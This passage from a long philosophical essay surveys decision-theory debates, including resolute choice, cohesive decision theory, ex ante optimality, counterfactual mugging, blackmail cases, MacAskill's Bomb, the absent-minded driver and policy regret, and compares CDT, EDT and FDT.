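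The new rule has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrates with numbers. Suppose harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer. Harvesting together will be worth 8 if conditions turn out well, which has a probability of 0.8, and nothing otherwise. A promise to return his neighbour's help whatever happens is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. But if conditions turn out badly, keeping the promise leaves him with 0, when he could have had 5 by never making it. Under the new rule, he should then break it. His neighbour can foresee this. Helping him would bring her 10 if he returns the help and nothing if he doesn't, an average of 8, and she can get 9 by harvesting alone. So she refuses, and he gets 5 instead of an average of 6.4.

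Gauthier's remedy is to judge the promise as part of a wider policy. A farmer who regularly makes risky promises may be better off, even after keeping an unlucky one, than if he had never had the policy. The same reasoning makes some threats rational. But it can't justify a threat so terrible that carrying it out would outweigh everything the policy had gained, even if making the threat was an excellent bet. Gauthier accepts that no account of an agent's reasons can make her actions look best from every point in time.

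Greene thinks Gauthier's later rule succeeds with assurances but fails with threats. If a predictor rewards people who would carry out their threats, those who follow the rule don't get the reward.

### Resolute choice

McClennen's rule, from his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, avoids the uncertainty about which earlier time matters. An agent who recognizes that a plan is best resolves to follow it, and when the time comes she acts on that resolution even if another act now looks better. Greene compares a resolution to an anchor dropped at the moment the agent made it.

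If a *resolute chooser* learns about Newcomb's predictor before he makes his forecast, she resolves to take one box and later does so. In the usual version of the problem, however, she learns about him only once the boxes are in front of her. She has made no resolution, so she takes both boxes, as CDT prescribes.

Greene objects that a rule that depends on what the agent *would* have resolved can sometimes earn more than one that depends on what she did resolve. An accurate predictor can foresee what unwarned people will do, and any who would take one box anyway get the million.

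### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Christopher Meacham reached a hypothetical rule through a puzzle that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one at ever shorter intervals. The first piece is worth ½ a unit of utility to her, the second ¼, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. Accepting one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so she is better off accepting each piece whatever she does about the others. CDT and EDT both lead her to take them all, which leaves her with 1 − 10 = −9.

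Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, blame Eve's trouble on her inability to bind herself rather than on the theories. They say CDT and EDT would let her commit irrevocably to stopping after a hundred pieces if she could.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) finds this defense of CDT and EDT unconvincing because it amounts to the claim that Eve would have been fine in a different situation. It would be unfair to hold her downfall against either theory if no theory could have saved her without binding. But a theory could have saved her by recommending the acts she would have wanted to bind herself to.

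His *cohesive decision theory* does this. Let S be a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an option to every decision problem the agent could face. Then:

> Cohesive value of S = Σ ic(*w* : S) × u(*w*)

Here *w* is a complete way the world could be, and u(*w*) is its utility. ic stands for the agent's initial probabilities, which Meacham thinks are best understood as those she should have with no evidence. The colon is a placeholder. Replacing it with ordinary conditional probability gives an evidential version of the theory, and replacing it with the effects of following S gives a causal version. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does what it prescribes for the problem she faces.

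(The first of Meacham's two versions uses the agent's initial utilities. The second uses her present utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial probabilities might have been.)

The result resembles UDT, though Meacham doesn't describe the agent as an algorithm. An agent following the evidential version takes one box in Newcomb's problem, whether or not the boxes are transparent. Greene objects that this agent would also refrain from smoking in the lesion case, so he turns to the causal version and finds it unclear what that version recommends in Newcomb's problem.

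His difficulty is that the effects of following a strategy depend on whether the forecast has already happened, and an agent with no evidence doesn't know what time it is. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and let *r* be her probability that the forecast is still to come. If it is, one-boxing gains her $999,000. If it isn't, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

> *r* × $999,000 > (1 − *r*) × $1,000

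which means that *r* must be greater than 0.001. How likely is it, given no evidence at all, that a certain day in July 2017 has not yet arrived? Greene thinks such probabilities may be impossible to specify. Even if we could specify them, we could change the theory's advice by moving the forecast to an earlier date, which shouldn't matter if one-boxers would still be richer.

Meacham might answer that a comprehensive strategy covers the agent's whole life, so we should imagine her following it from the beginning. She would then need only ask whether the forecast came before her birth. Meacham says that even a CDT agent who could bind herself would take both boxes if the forecast came first. This reading makes the theory more definite, but an agent who follows it gives up the million if the forecast came before her birth.

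Meacham himself mentions another awkward case, in which an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that if she goes there she will start drinking. The strategy "go to the bar and don't drink" has a higher value than staying at home, because the formula evaluates each strategy as if she will follow all of it. So cohesive decision theory recommends going to the bar, which may be dangerous advice if she won't follow the rest of the strategy.

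### Making oneself irrational

All these rules assume that if it is rational to become a certain kind of decision-maker, it is rational to choose as such a person would. Derek Parfit denies this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a case he calls *Schelling's answer to armed robbery*.

A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold. The robber threatens to start killing the man's children unless he gets the gold in five minutes. The man fears that if he hands over the gold, the robber will kill him and the children so that nobody can help the police catch him. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to prove he is serious. The man has a drug that makes people extremely irrational for a short time, and he takes it. When the robber threatens the children, the man says that he loves them and asks the robber to go ahead. When the robber tortures him, he complains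 of the agony and asks for more. Threats are now useless, so the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive.

Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit says that what the man did under its influence was not, even though it was part of a rational plan. Similarly, a two-boxer can say that it is rational to make oneself a one-boxer but irrational to take one box.

Gauthier thinks an argument of this kind depends on a false comparison between acts and beliefs. It might be useful to believe something without good evidence, but that wouldn't make the belief true. His opponent thinks that, similarly, a way of deliberating can be useful even though the acts it leads to are irrational. Gauthier replies that truth gives us a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how useful our methods are, and that acts have no such standard. We judge deliberation by how well it serves the agent's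 aims, both through the acts it selects and through the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere promise.

In Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*, a donor will pay an agent $1,000,000 if at midnight she sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She gets the money for the intention, whether or not she later drinks. Kavka thinks it can't be rational to drink the toxin once the money is hers, and if she knows she won't drink it, she can't sincerely intend to. Gauthier thinks she should form the intention and then drink, and he says it is mad not to be the sort of person who would.

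Gauthier admits that his opponent's view is consistent, but he objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own purpose when another account would not. Causal decision theorists, however, have an independent standard for judging acts, which is whether they make things go better from now on. Gauthier offers an alternative to that standard without showing that the standard is wrong.

A better answer to Parfit is that the robber leaves because threats won't get the safe open. He would also have left if the man had been sane and had predictably refused to give in. On this view, refusing was the rational policy, and the man needed a drug only because he couldn't trust himself to refuse or couldn't convince the robber that he would. Newcomb's predictor likewise pays for one-boxing whether or not the agent had to make herself irrational to do it.

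This answer explains why the man's refusal could be rational, but not everything else he does. Asking for more torture is silly even if no better drug was available, and it would be strange to call it rational just because it came with the best procedure he could get. So the argument from a good procedure to a rational act seems to need a restriction. It is most plausible when the benefit comes from the agent's disposition to perform that particular act, as in Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, and it fails when the benefit comes from something else the procedure does. One-boxers can accept that Parfit's case refutes the unrestricted argument, because their position doesn't depend on it.

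### The best program for a given machine

The man with the drug had to choose among the procedures he could get. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian built a theory of optimality around limits of this kind in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call programs optimal, rather than acts, because working out the best act takes time, and the best act may have changed by the time an agent finds it.

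Let M be a machine, E a class of environments with probabilities attached, and U a measure of how well things go. Each program *l* that M can run produces some pattern of behaviour, which we can write as Agent(*l*, M). V is the expected value of that behaviour. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program for the same machine has a higher

> V(Agent(*l*, M), E, U)

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that sorts mail. Suppose each letter reaches the chutes two seconds after it passes the camera. A slow program reads 98% of addresses correctly but needs three seconds, while a fast one reads 90% correctly in one second. The fast program is better on this machine, even though it is less accurate. If the computer were twice as fast, the slow program would finish in 1.5 seconds and be the better choice.

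Finding the best program is usually too hard, so they also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine once the problems are complex enough. This standard makes it possible to deal with unknown deadlines. Suppose a program makes a series of attempts lasting 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and keeps the best answer so far. In the worst case, the deadline comes just before the 8-second attempt ends, when almost 15 seconds have passed and the longest completed attempt took 4. Once the first attempt is over, the program has always completed an attempt lasting more than a quarter of the time used, so a machine four times as fast would make up for not knowing the deadline.

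The formulas for CDT, EDT and FDT don't specify how much an agent should think, but bounded optimality does. An agent might try to decide how long to deliberate, but that decision also takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend on it. Comparing whole programs avoids this regress because V already reflects whatever a program loses by thinking. A machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others for the chosen E and U. The best program on average may still lose to a rival in some environments, so this result is consistent with the existence of evil problems.

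Greene's *non-idealized* decision theory has a similar form but uses a weighted average over a fixed set of problems instead of V. He points out that limits on thinking matter only if we vary theories, since an act has the same effects whatever process selects it.

To apply the definition, however, somebody has to specify the class of environments and their probabilities, and a different choice may make a different program best. They also have to find the best program, which may be much harder than anything the program itself has to do. The original definition also lets a program affect its environment only through the actions it produces. In Newcomb's problem, we must therefore decide whether replacing the program also changes the forecast, which bounded optimality doesn't settle. The best program takes both boxes if the contents of box B are part of a fixed environment, but only one if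 we extend the definition so that the predictor examines whichever program we install.

### Deciding what to do and deciding what to build

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. Philosophers who defend CDT usually propose it as a *criterion*, a statement of what makes an act rational, and needn't recommend it as a *procedure* for people to follow or for engineers to put into machines. William MacAskill objects that FDT's defenders often seem to be asking which procedure is best, so it is odd for them to treat CDT and EDT as rivals. Someone who thinks two-boxing is rational can consistently build a machine that takes one box, since building it before the forecast causes her to get the million.

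The distinction removes some of the disagreement, because CDT and FDT will often recommend building the same machine if nobody has yet made a forecast about it. It also explains why researchers who design agents and philosophers who assess choices can draw opposite conclusions from the same example.

But success-first theorists think they are still addressing the rationality of acts. Greene bases his account of which *acts* are rational on which theories succeed. A causal decision theorist who says that Greene has merely described a good procedure is assuming that an act's rationality doesn't depend on which theories succeed, and Greene denies that.

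Keeping the questions apart also raises a practical difficulty. In the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Scott Garrabrant warns that it can be catastrophic for an agent to pretend to be an ideal reasoner. Demski replies that a true ideal of rationality should give sound advice to limited agents too. A criterion that people should not try to follow seems to fall short of that.

Suppose a two-boxer builds a machine to one-box for her in Newcomb's problem, with a switch that lets her override it. The predictor forecasts which boxes will finally be taken, so he has to forecast whether she will use the switch. If she accepts CDT as a criterion and acts on it, she will override the machine, so he leaves box B empty and she gains nothing from having built it. She could have avoided this by locking the switch beforehand, which is Schwarz's kind of commitment. Without a lock, how well the machine does depends on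 what she thinks it is rational to do when the time comes to choose.

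## Optimal before or after the evidence arrives

A policy is *ex ante optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected value given the agent's beliefs before she observes anything about her situation. An act can also be best given everything she knows when she performs it. The two-boxer who locks the switch on her one-boxing machine does so to secure the ex ante optimal policy, because she expects to prefer two-boxing once she is in front of the boxes.

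In most decisions the two standards agree. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches but has learned that she prefers hummus. He worries that going by her earlier beliefs would mean choosing avocado. Abram Demski replies in a comment on the critique that she should use those beliefs to rank whole policies. Suppose she had thought it 70% likely that she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other 6. By her earlier beliefs, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 8.8, while choosing whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected value of 10. The second policy is therefore optimal ex ante, and following it now means choosing hummus.

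The value of a policy is a sum over the observations an agent might make. Each term is the probability of an observation times the value of what she gets after it. If her response to one observation affects neither the probabilities nor what she gets after other observations, she can maximize the sum by choosing the best act for each observation separately. The standards of optimality before and after the evidence arrives can conflict only when her response has one of these effects.

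In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, what an agent would do if she saw the million affects how likely she is to see it. Given the agreed payoffs, leaving the $1,000 is therefore part of the ex ante optimal policy, although taking it is the best act for someone who already sees two full boxes.

### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a perfect predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, so he asks her to pay. Nesov adds that she learned about the game and the result at the same time, so she could not commit to paying beforehand, and that she will never meet the predictor again.

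> Paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
>
> Refusing: $0

A UDT agent therefore pays the $100. CDT and EDT agents refuse, because after tails the payment gains them nothing. The two standards can conflict even if the predictor is imperfect. If he is equally reliable about payers and refusers, paying is ex ante optimal whenever he is right more than 50.5% of the time.

Paying after tails is harder to accept than leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes case, because someone who leaves the $1,000 gets a million dollars, while someone who pays after tails gets nothing in return. Nesov asks whether giving up money for a benefit that is only counterfactual can be "an example of winning".

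A participant in an online discussion used a symmetrical version of the case to defend paying. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and afterwards he gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. People who pay always gain $9,900, and people who refuse always get nothing. This shows that being willing to pay can guarantee a profit, but it doesn't settle the original case, where, after tails, everyone who pays ends up poorer than everyone who refuses.

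### Two kinds of blackmail

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a man who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. She predicts people's responses extremely well, though not infallibly, and tends to leave alone anyone who would refuse to pay. The man is certain that nothing like this will happen to him again, so refusing won't discourage future blackmailers. According to Schwarz, functional decision theory recommends refusing, which Schwarz considers insane.

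Whether refusing is ex ante optimal depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly approaches people who would refuse. Suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000 and that she demands $1 from everyone who would pay. If she also approaches 1% of refusers, they lose an average of $10,000, and an FDT agent should pay. Refusing is better on average only if she approaches fewer than one refuser in a million. If she approaches one in ten million, refusers lose an average of 10 cents. Even then, a man she has actually approached loses $1 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing.

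A commenter complained that Schwarz had overlooked this dependence. Schwarz replied that he only needs a blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and that such a blackmailer is possible. He is right, but it is hard to imagine a blackmailer who makes this mistake only once in ten million cases. Some of our horror at refusing may come from picturing an ordinary blackmailer, whom FDT agents would pay too. The horror also fades when the demand is larger. If the blackmailer wants $99,000 and ruin would cost $100,000, refusing is better on average as long as she approaches refusers less than 99% as often as payers.

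*XOR blackmail*, from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, divides the theories differently. (XOR means "one or the other but not both".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. She receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

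Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and the predictor is never wrong. The only people who get the letter are then those who would pay and have no termites, and those who would refuse and have termites.

> Average loss for payers: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
>
> Average loss for refusers: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Refusing is ex ante optimal. But among people with the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. An EDT agent compares these losses and pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't remove termites. An FDT agent also refuses, reasoning that a different decision might have changed whether she got the letter, but not whether her house is infested. Levinstein and Soares prefer this case to the smoking lesion as an argument against EDT because the homeowner needn't be unsure about her own desires and the tickle defence doesn't help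 her.

Here CDT gives the ex ante optimal answer, so the dispute about when to judge a choice isn't simply between FDT and CDT. CDT no longer does so if the predictor first puts termites in the house of everyone he expects to refuse, and then writes to everybody. Payers now lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000, so paying is ex ante optimal. A CDT agent still refuses, because by the time she reads the letter, paying can't affect whether she has termites.

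### A bomb in plain view

The most extreme of these cases is MacAskill's *Bomb*. The agent is the last person in the universe and has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and if it took Left, she left both boxes empty. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she expected the agent to take Right.

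CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's decision function had output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would have been no bomb. If burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing $10 million, agents who would take Left even on seeing the bomb lose less than a trillionth of a cent on average, while those who would take Right lose $100. Left remains ex ante optimal unless death is worse for the agent than losing $100 trillion trillion.

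| Case | Choice | Average over everyone who might face it | Someone already in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Gains $4,950 | Loses $100 |
| | Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Blackmail, one refuser in ten million approached | Pay | Loses $1 | Loses $1 |
| | Refuse | Loses $0.10 | Loses $1,000,000 |
| XOR blackmail, 1% of houses infested | Pay | Loses $10,990 | Loses $1,000 |
| | Refuse | Loses $10,000 | Loses $1,000,000 |
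| Bomb | Left | Loses almost nothing | Burns to death |
| | Right | Loses $100 | Loses $100 |

MacAskill thinks Bomb refutes FDT because FDT violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who knows exactly what each option would bring her should take the one that brings her the most. She doesn't need a theory of expected value to see this.

Another commenter on the critique asks what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. An agent who sees the bomb then knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and every theory recommends Right. The conflict arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb, because the agent then can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she should still take Right, since this saves her life if she is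 real and she loses nothing if she is a simulation about to end. The commenter points out that UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent. Someone replied that a selfish person would have bound herself to Left before looking. However, the agent in this case did not bind herself and still has to choose.

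### The absent-minded driver

A conflict of this kind seems to arise even without a predictor. In an example by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver is going home at night on a road with two exits. The first exit leads somewhere dangerous, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

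He therefore can't plan to do different things at the two exits. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by randomizing. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

> *p* × (1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

Now he comes to an exit. Drivers with this policy always reach the first exit and reach the second two-thirds of the time, so he puts the probability that he is at the first at 3/5. He wonders whether to use a different probability, *q*, from here on. If he is at the first exit, this is worth 4*q* − 3*q*², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4 × (1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. So he calculates

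> 0.6 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*q*)

Keeping to 2/3 gives 1.6, while switching to 1/3 gives 1.8, the highest value available. He has learned only what he expected to learn, but he now wants to exit more often because he may already be at the turn for home.

If he acts on this at every exit, he will average 1 per drive instead of 4/3. He doesn't get the 1.8 he calculated because the calculation combines a new policy with the probability of being at the first exit under the old one. Wells found a similar fault in the baseball example. If the driver corrects the probability and recalculates until his answer stops changing, he settles on 4/9, which averages about 1.19 per drive and is still worse than his original policy.

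A different calculation removes the conflict. Suppose he decides only about the exit in front of him and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other one. If he is at the first exit, continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. At the second, it is worth 1. So continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. This seems the better calculation, since a decision at one exit doesn't change what he does at the other. Because he is indifferent between continuing and exiting, he has no reason to depart from his policy, but the calculation also gives him no reason to continue exactly two-thirds of the time. That figure comes from the calculation he made before setting off.

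The example also shows that we have to decide whether to average over exits or over drives. A driver who continues past the first exit reaches two exits in one drive, so averaging over exits gives him more weight. He presumably cares about how his drives end, which is a reason to average over drives.

### Who belongs in the average

FDT's defenders say its followers rarely face the situations in which it harms them so much. Demski compares someone who takes Left in Bomb to a gambler who took a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds in her favour and lost. It was still a good bet, even though it looks bad once she knows the result.

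The comparison is imperfect, because a gambler whose bet has been settled has nothing left to decide. Suppose instead that a predictor stakes $2 against her $1 on a fair coin, and will pay her winnings only if he expects that she would pay if she lost. People who would pay gain an average of 50 cents, and people who wouldn't gain nothing. She loses the toss, and no one can make her pay. Guaranteed Payoffs forbids her to pay, just as it forbids Parfit's traveller to reward the driver once he is home. Many people who object to taking the bomb would pay in both cases, so the principle is less obvious than it looks. But they may be moved by honesty or gratitude, and we would need to remove those motives from the cases before relying on their judgement.

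Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across the whole population, but he denies that this is the right test. The man in his example already faces a blackmailer, so he can't choose never to have met her. Schwarz would rather compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He says selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, though he admits he can't prove that it is the right one.

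Demski thinks a description of a decision problem should include how agents get into it, and that we should score them over that whole process. MacAskill does need the process to explain why the predictor is reliable. Without it, someone simply finds a bomb in one box and a $100 charge on the other, and FDT recommends Right too. But the agent can use information about how she got there without trying to do well over the whole process. A prisoner may know that most people with her upbringing never go to prison, but that doesn't make their average income relevant to her next decision.

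The two sides therefore average over different people. FDT's defenders include everyone the predictor might examine, most of whom never see a demand or a bomb. Schwarz and MacAskill include only people already in the situation and hold fixed whatever led to it. An evidentialist also includes only people in the situation but lets the facts vary with their choices, so she pays in XOR blackmail.

The larger population is the right one for comparing how well the theories' followers do. Comparing one blackmailed refuser with one blackmailed payer ignores that there may be ten million times as many blackmailed payers as blackmailed refusers. But the man in Schwarz's example knows he isn't a random member of the larger population. If he cares only about what happens to him from now on, the refusers whom the blackmailer never approached give him no reason to accept ruin. An FDT agent can reply that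 he should follow the policy he would have wanted before he met the blackmailer. That is a view about what makes an act rational, and the average outcome in the larger population doesn't establish it.

Schwarz and MacAskill also offer ways to get the benefits of refusing without FDT. MacAskill proposes *global* causal decision theory, which judges acts, dispositions and anything else by what they cause. On this view, giving in to the blackmailer may be the right act even if the right disposition is to refuse. Schwarz would change what the agent wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. A commenter objects that this abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them. The objection doesn't matter much to someone designing an agent if the proud agent does well. It matters more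 to a man who isn't proud and wants to know what to do, since telling him to care about something else doesn't answer his question. Schwarz also admits that his proud agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Does FDT pick the best policy?

The defence from averages assumes that FDT agents follow ex ante optimal policies. Schwarz's example *Procreation* casts doubt on this. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them.

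His own policy had no effect on his father's. Anyone choosing a policy for him alone, even before his birth, would want him to remain childless, so FDT leads him to a worse life than CDT would. FDT recommends having children because it requires him to suppose that if he decided differently, his father would have too. One commenter objected that the story is impossible, since the father had the same reason to have children only if his own father had faced the choice too, and so on back. Schwarz replied that the man need only have reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. The example then seems coherent, but without a proper account of what depends on the function's output, it is hard to say how FDT would handle it.

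MacAskill points to the same gap with a version of Newcomb's problem in which Scots tend to take one box, English people tend to take two, and the predictor goes by nationality alone. The predictor isn't computing anything like the agent's decision function, so on the natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor makes his forecasts. By the ex ante standard, however, two-boxing is correct here, because a Scot's policy doesn't change the forecast and taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000. Demski accepts that FDT agents should sometimes take both boxes when the forecast is only correlated with their choice.

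If there is such a difference between a predictor and a mere correlation, we could turn one into the other by tiny steps, and FDT's advice would have to flip at some step. MacAskill finds that implausible. Demski answers that any theory's advice can flip when two options are almost equally good. His answer works if dependence on the agent's decision function comes in degrees, because the options will then be nearly tied when the advice flips. But if dependence is all-or-nothing, a tiny physical change could move the value of one-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

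MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours would omit it, and omits the sign wherever ours would show it. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means what it means to us, but the same function if the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers, and nothing inside the machines determines which of these is the case.

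This is a serious problem for a theory that relies on sameness of function, but less so for ex ante optimality. To find the best policy, we need to know what the agent would observe and receive under each policy, and a complete description of the problem can give us this without specifying which functions anyone computes. Demski makes a similar point when he recommends UDT as the clearer theory. He says UDT has a well-defined standard of success for problems we can write as a single-player game tree, and that it is best by that standard.

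### Before what?

In the absent-minded driver problem, "before" means the moment the driver sets off. Counterfactual mugging has no such moment, because the agent learns about the game and the result of the coin toss at the same time. Paying is optimal given the beliefs of someone who knows about the game but not the result, and the agent was never in that position.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* examines where the two probabilities of 0.5 come from. With a physical coin, we can say that each result had a probability of one half until the predictor tossed it. But suppose he uses the parity of some distant digit of pi instead, and asks for $100 because the digit is odd. The digit could not have been even, but an agent who couldn't work it out would have given each parity a probability of one half and would have wanted to pay. An agent who had already calculated it would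 have seen no chance of getting the $10,000. To apply the ex ante standard, we have to decide how much of the agent's mathematical knowledge to ignore.

We also have to decide which predictors she should have expected to meet. A comment below *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the original predictor and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose she meets No-mega with probability *p* and the original predictor otherwise. People who would pay receive (1 − *p*) × $4,950 on average, and people who would refuse receive *p* × $10,000. Refusing is therefore ex ante optimal if *p* is more than about 33%. An agent who has lost the toss knows that she met the original predictor, but by the ex ante standard she still has to consider how likely she was to meet No-mega.

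One philosopher is sympathetic to violating Guaranteed Payoffs, the rule against throwing away value for certain, but finds it very unclear what theories that violate it recommend. He asks how far back an agent should go when choosing a policy. As a child she may have belonged to a religion that she now rejects, and it would be odd to follow the policy that looked best then. If she goes back before birth, she has to imagine someone without a body or a past, and decide which facts of logic that person knows. There may never have been a time when she knew everything she is supposed to remember and nothing she is supposed to forget. Even if we could specify the right beliefs, working out which policy is best given those beliefs might be impossibly hard. A stranded traveller might conclude that he should pay his rescuer, or that he should refuse the lift so that people like him will stay out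 of deserts. The philosopher adds that someone who has given up Guaranteed Payoffs has lost a useful check on bad reasoning.

The difficulty is more serious in some cases than in others. In XOR blackmail, refusing is ex ante optimal at any rate of infestation below 100%. In counterfactual mugging with a coin, paying is ex ante optimal for anyone who initially gave heads a probability above about 1%. The optimal policy in Bomb is much more sensitive to the agent's prior beliefs. Suppose she would give up $10 million to avoid burning to death. If, before reading the note, she thought there was more than a one in 100,000 chance that the story about the predictor was false and the bomb would be in Left whatever she was disposed to do, the ex ante optimal policy is to pay the $100 and take Right.

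## Optimality measured by learning, regret and selection

The ex ante standard depends on what the agent believed before she observed anything, and it is sometimes unclear what those beliefs should be. An agent who repeatedly faces the same kind of choice could rely on her record instead. A record also seems to avoid the dispute over what a two-boxer would have got by taking one box, because after enough rounds the agent has tried both.

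But to say whether her record is good, we still have to compare it with something.

### Regret when the opponent reacts

Researchers who study learning algorithms usually compare an algorithm's losses with those of the best fixed option. They call the difference *regret*, and consider an algorithm successful if its regret per round shrinks towards zero. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that this measure loses its meaning when the opponent reacts to the algorithm's earlier moves, and propose *policy regret* instead.

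Write X₁, X₂ and so on for the moves the player made, and fₜ for her loss in round *t*, which may depend on all her moves so far. Let *y* be the fixed option that makes the second sum smallest. Then:

> Ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, *y*)
>
> Policy regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σ fₜ(*y*, …, *y*)

If the player randomizes, we use her average loss. For ordinary regret, we imagine that she plays *y* in every round while the opponent still reacts to her original moves. For policy regret, we imagine that the opponent reacts to *y* instead.

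Suppose a player opens one of two doors in each of 1,000 rounds. The first round is free. If she opens the left door first, every later round costs her $1 whichever door she opens. If she opens the right door first, every later round is free. A player who starts with the left door loses $999. Her ordinary regret is zero, because in each later round the other door would also have cost $1. Her policy regret is $999, because she would have lost nothing by always opening the right door.

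An opponent like this can defeat any algorithm. He works out which door the algorithm is more likely to open first and makes that the costly one. The algorithm has at least a 50% chance of opening it, so its average loss is at least $499.50. Arora and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret per round will shrink to zero against every opponent with unlimited memory. The opponent resembles an evil problem, since he is designed around the algorithm. Learning can't help against him, because the player gets evidence only after the mistake is permanent.

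They prove a positive result for opponents whose reactions depend only on the current move and the previous *m* moves. The player can divide the rounds into batches longer than *m*, play one option throughout each batch, and give her learning algorithm only the average loss for the batch. Earlier batches affect at most the first *m* rounds of a new one, so the average mostly reflects how the opponent treats someone who keeps playing that option. With two options, a standard algorithm has an ordinary regret of at most about 3.1 × √*J* over *J* rounds. If the player uses it for a million rounds in batches of 100, against an opponent who remembers one move, the theorem limits her policy regret to about $41,000, or 4 cents a round. With more rounds and suitably longer batches, her policy regret per round goes to zero.

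*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an algorithm with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that it need not. Suppose a player plays 100 rounds against an opponent who cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move. The payoffs are the same as before ($2 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, $3 for a lone defector).

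| The player | Earns | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | $200 | $100 | $0 |
| Always defects | $102 | $0 | $98 |

The cooperator has ordinary regret because, in each round, defecting against an opponent who is about to cooperate would have earned $1 more. The defector has no ordinary regret, although she earns about half as much as the cooperator.

A CDT agent who plans all 100 rounds will cooperate in nearly all of them, because her moves *cause* the opponent's later moves. The difference between ordinary regret and policy regret therefore doesn't match the difference between two-boxing and one-boxing. In a single Newcomb problem, by contrast, the predictor acts before she does. Under policy regret, the forecast varies with her policy only if the description of the problem already treats it as a reaction to that policy. Using the measure therefore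 requires knowing how the opponent would have reacted to moves the player never made.

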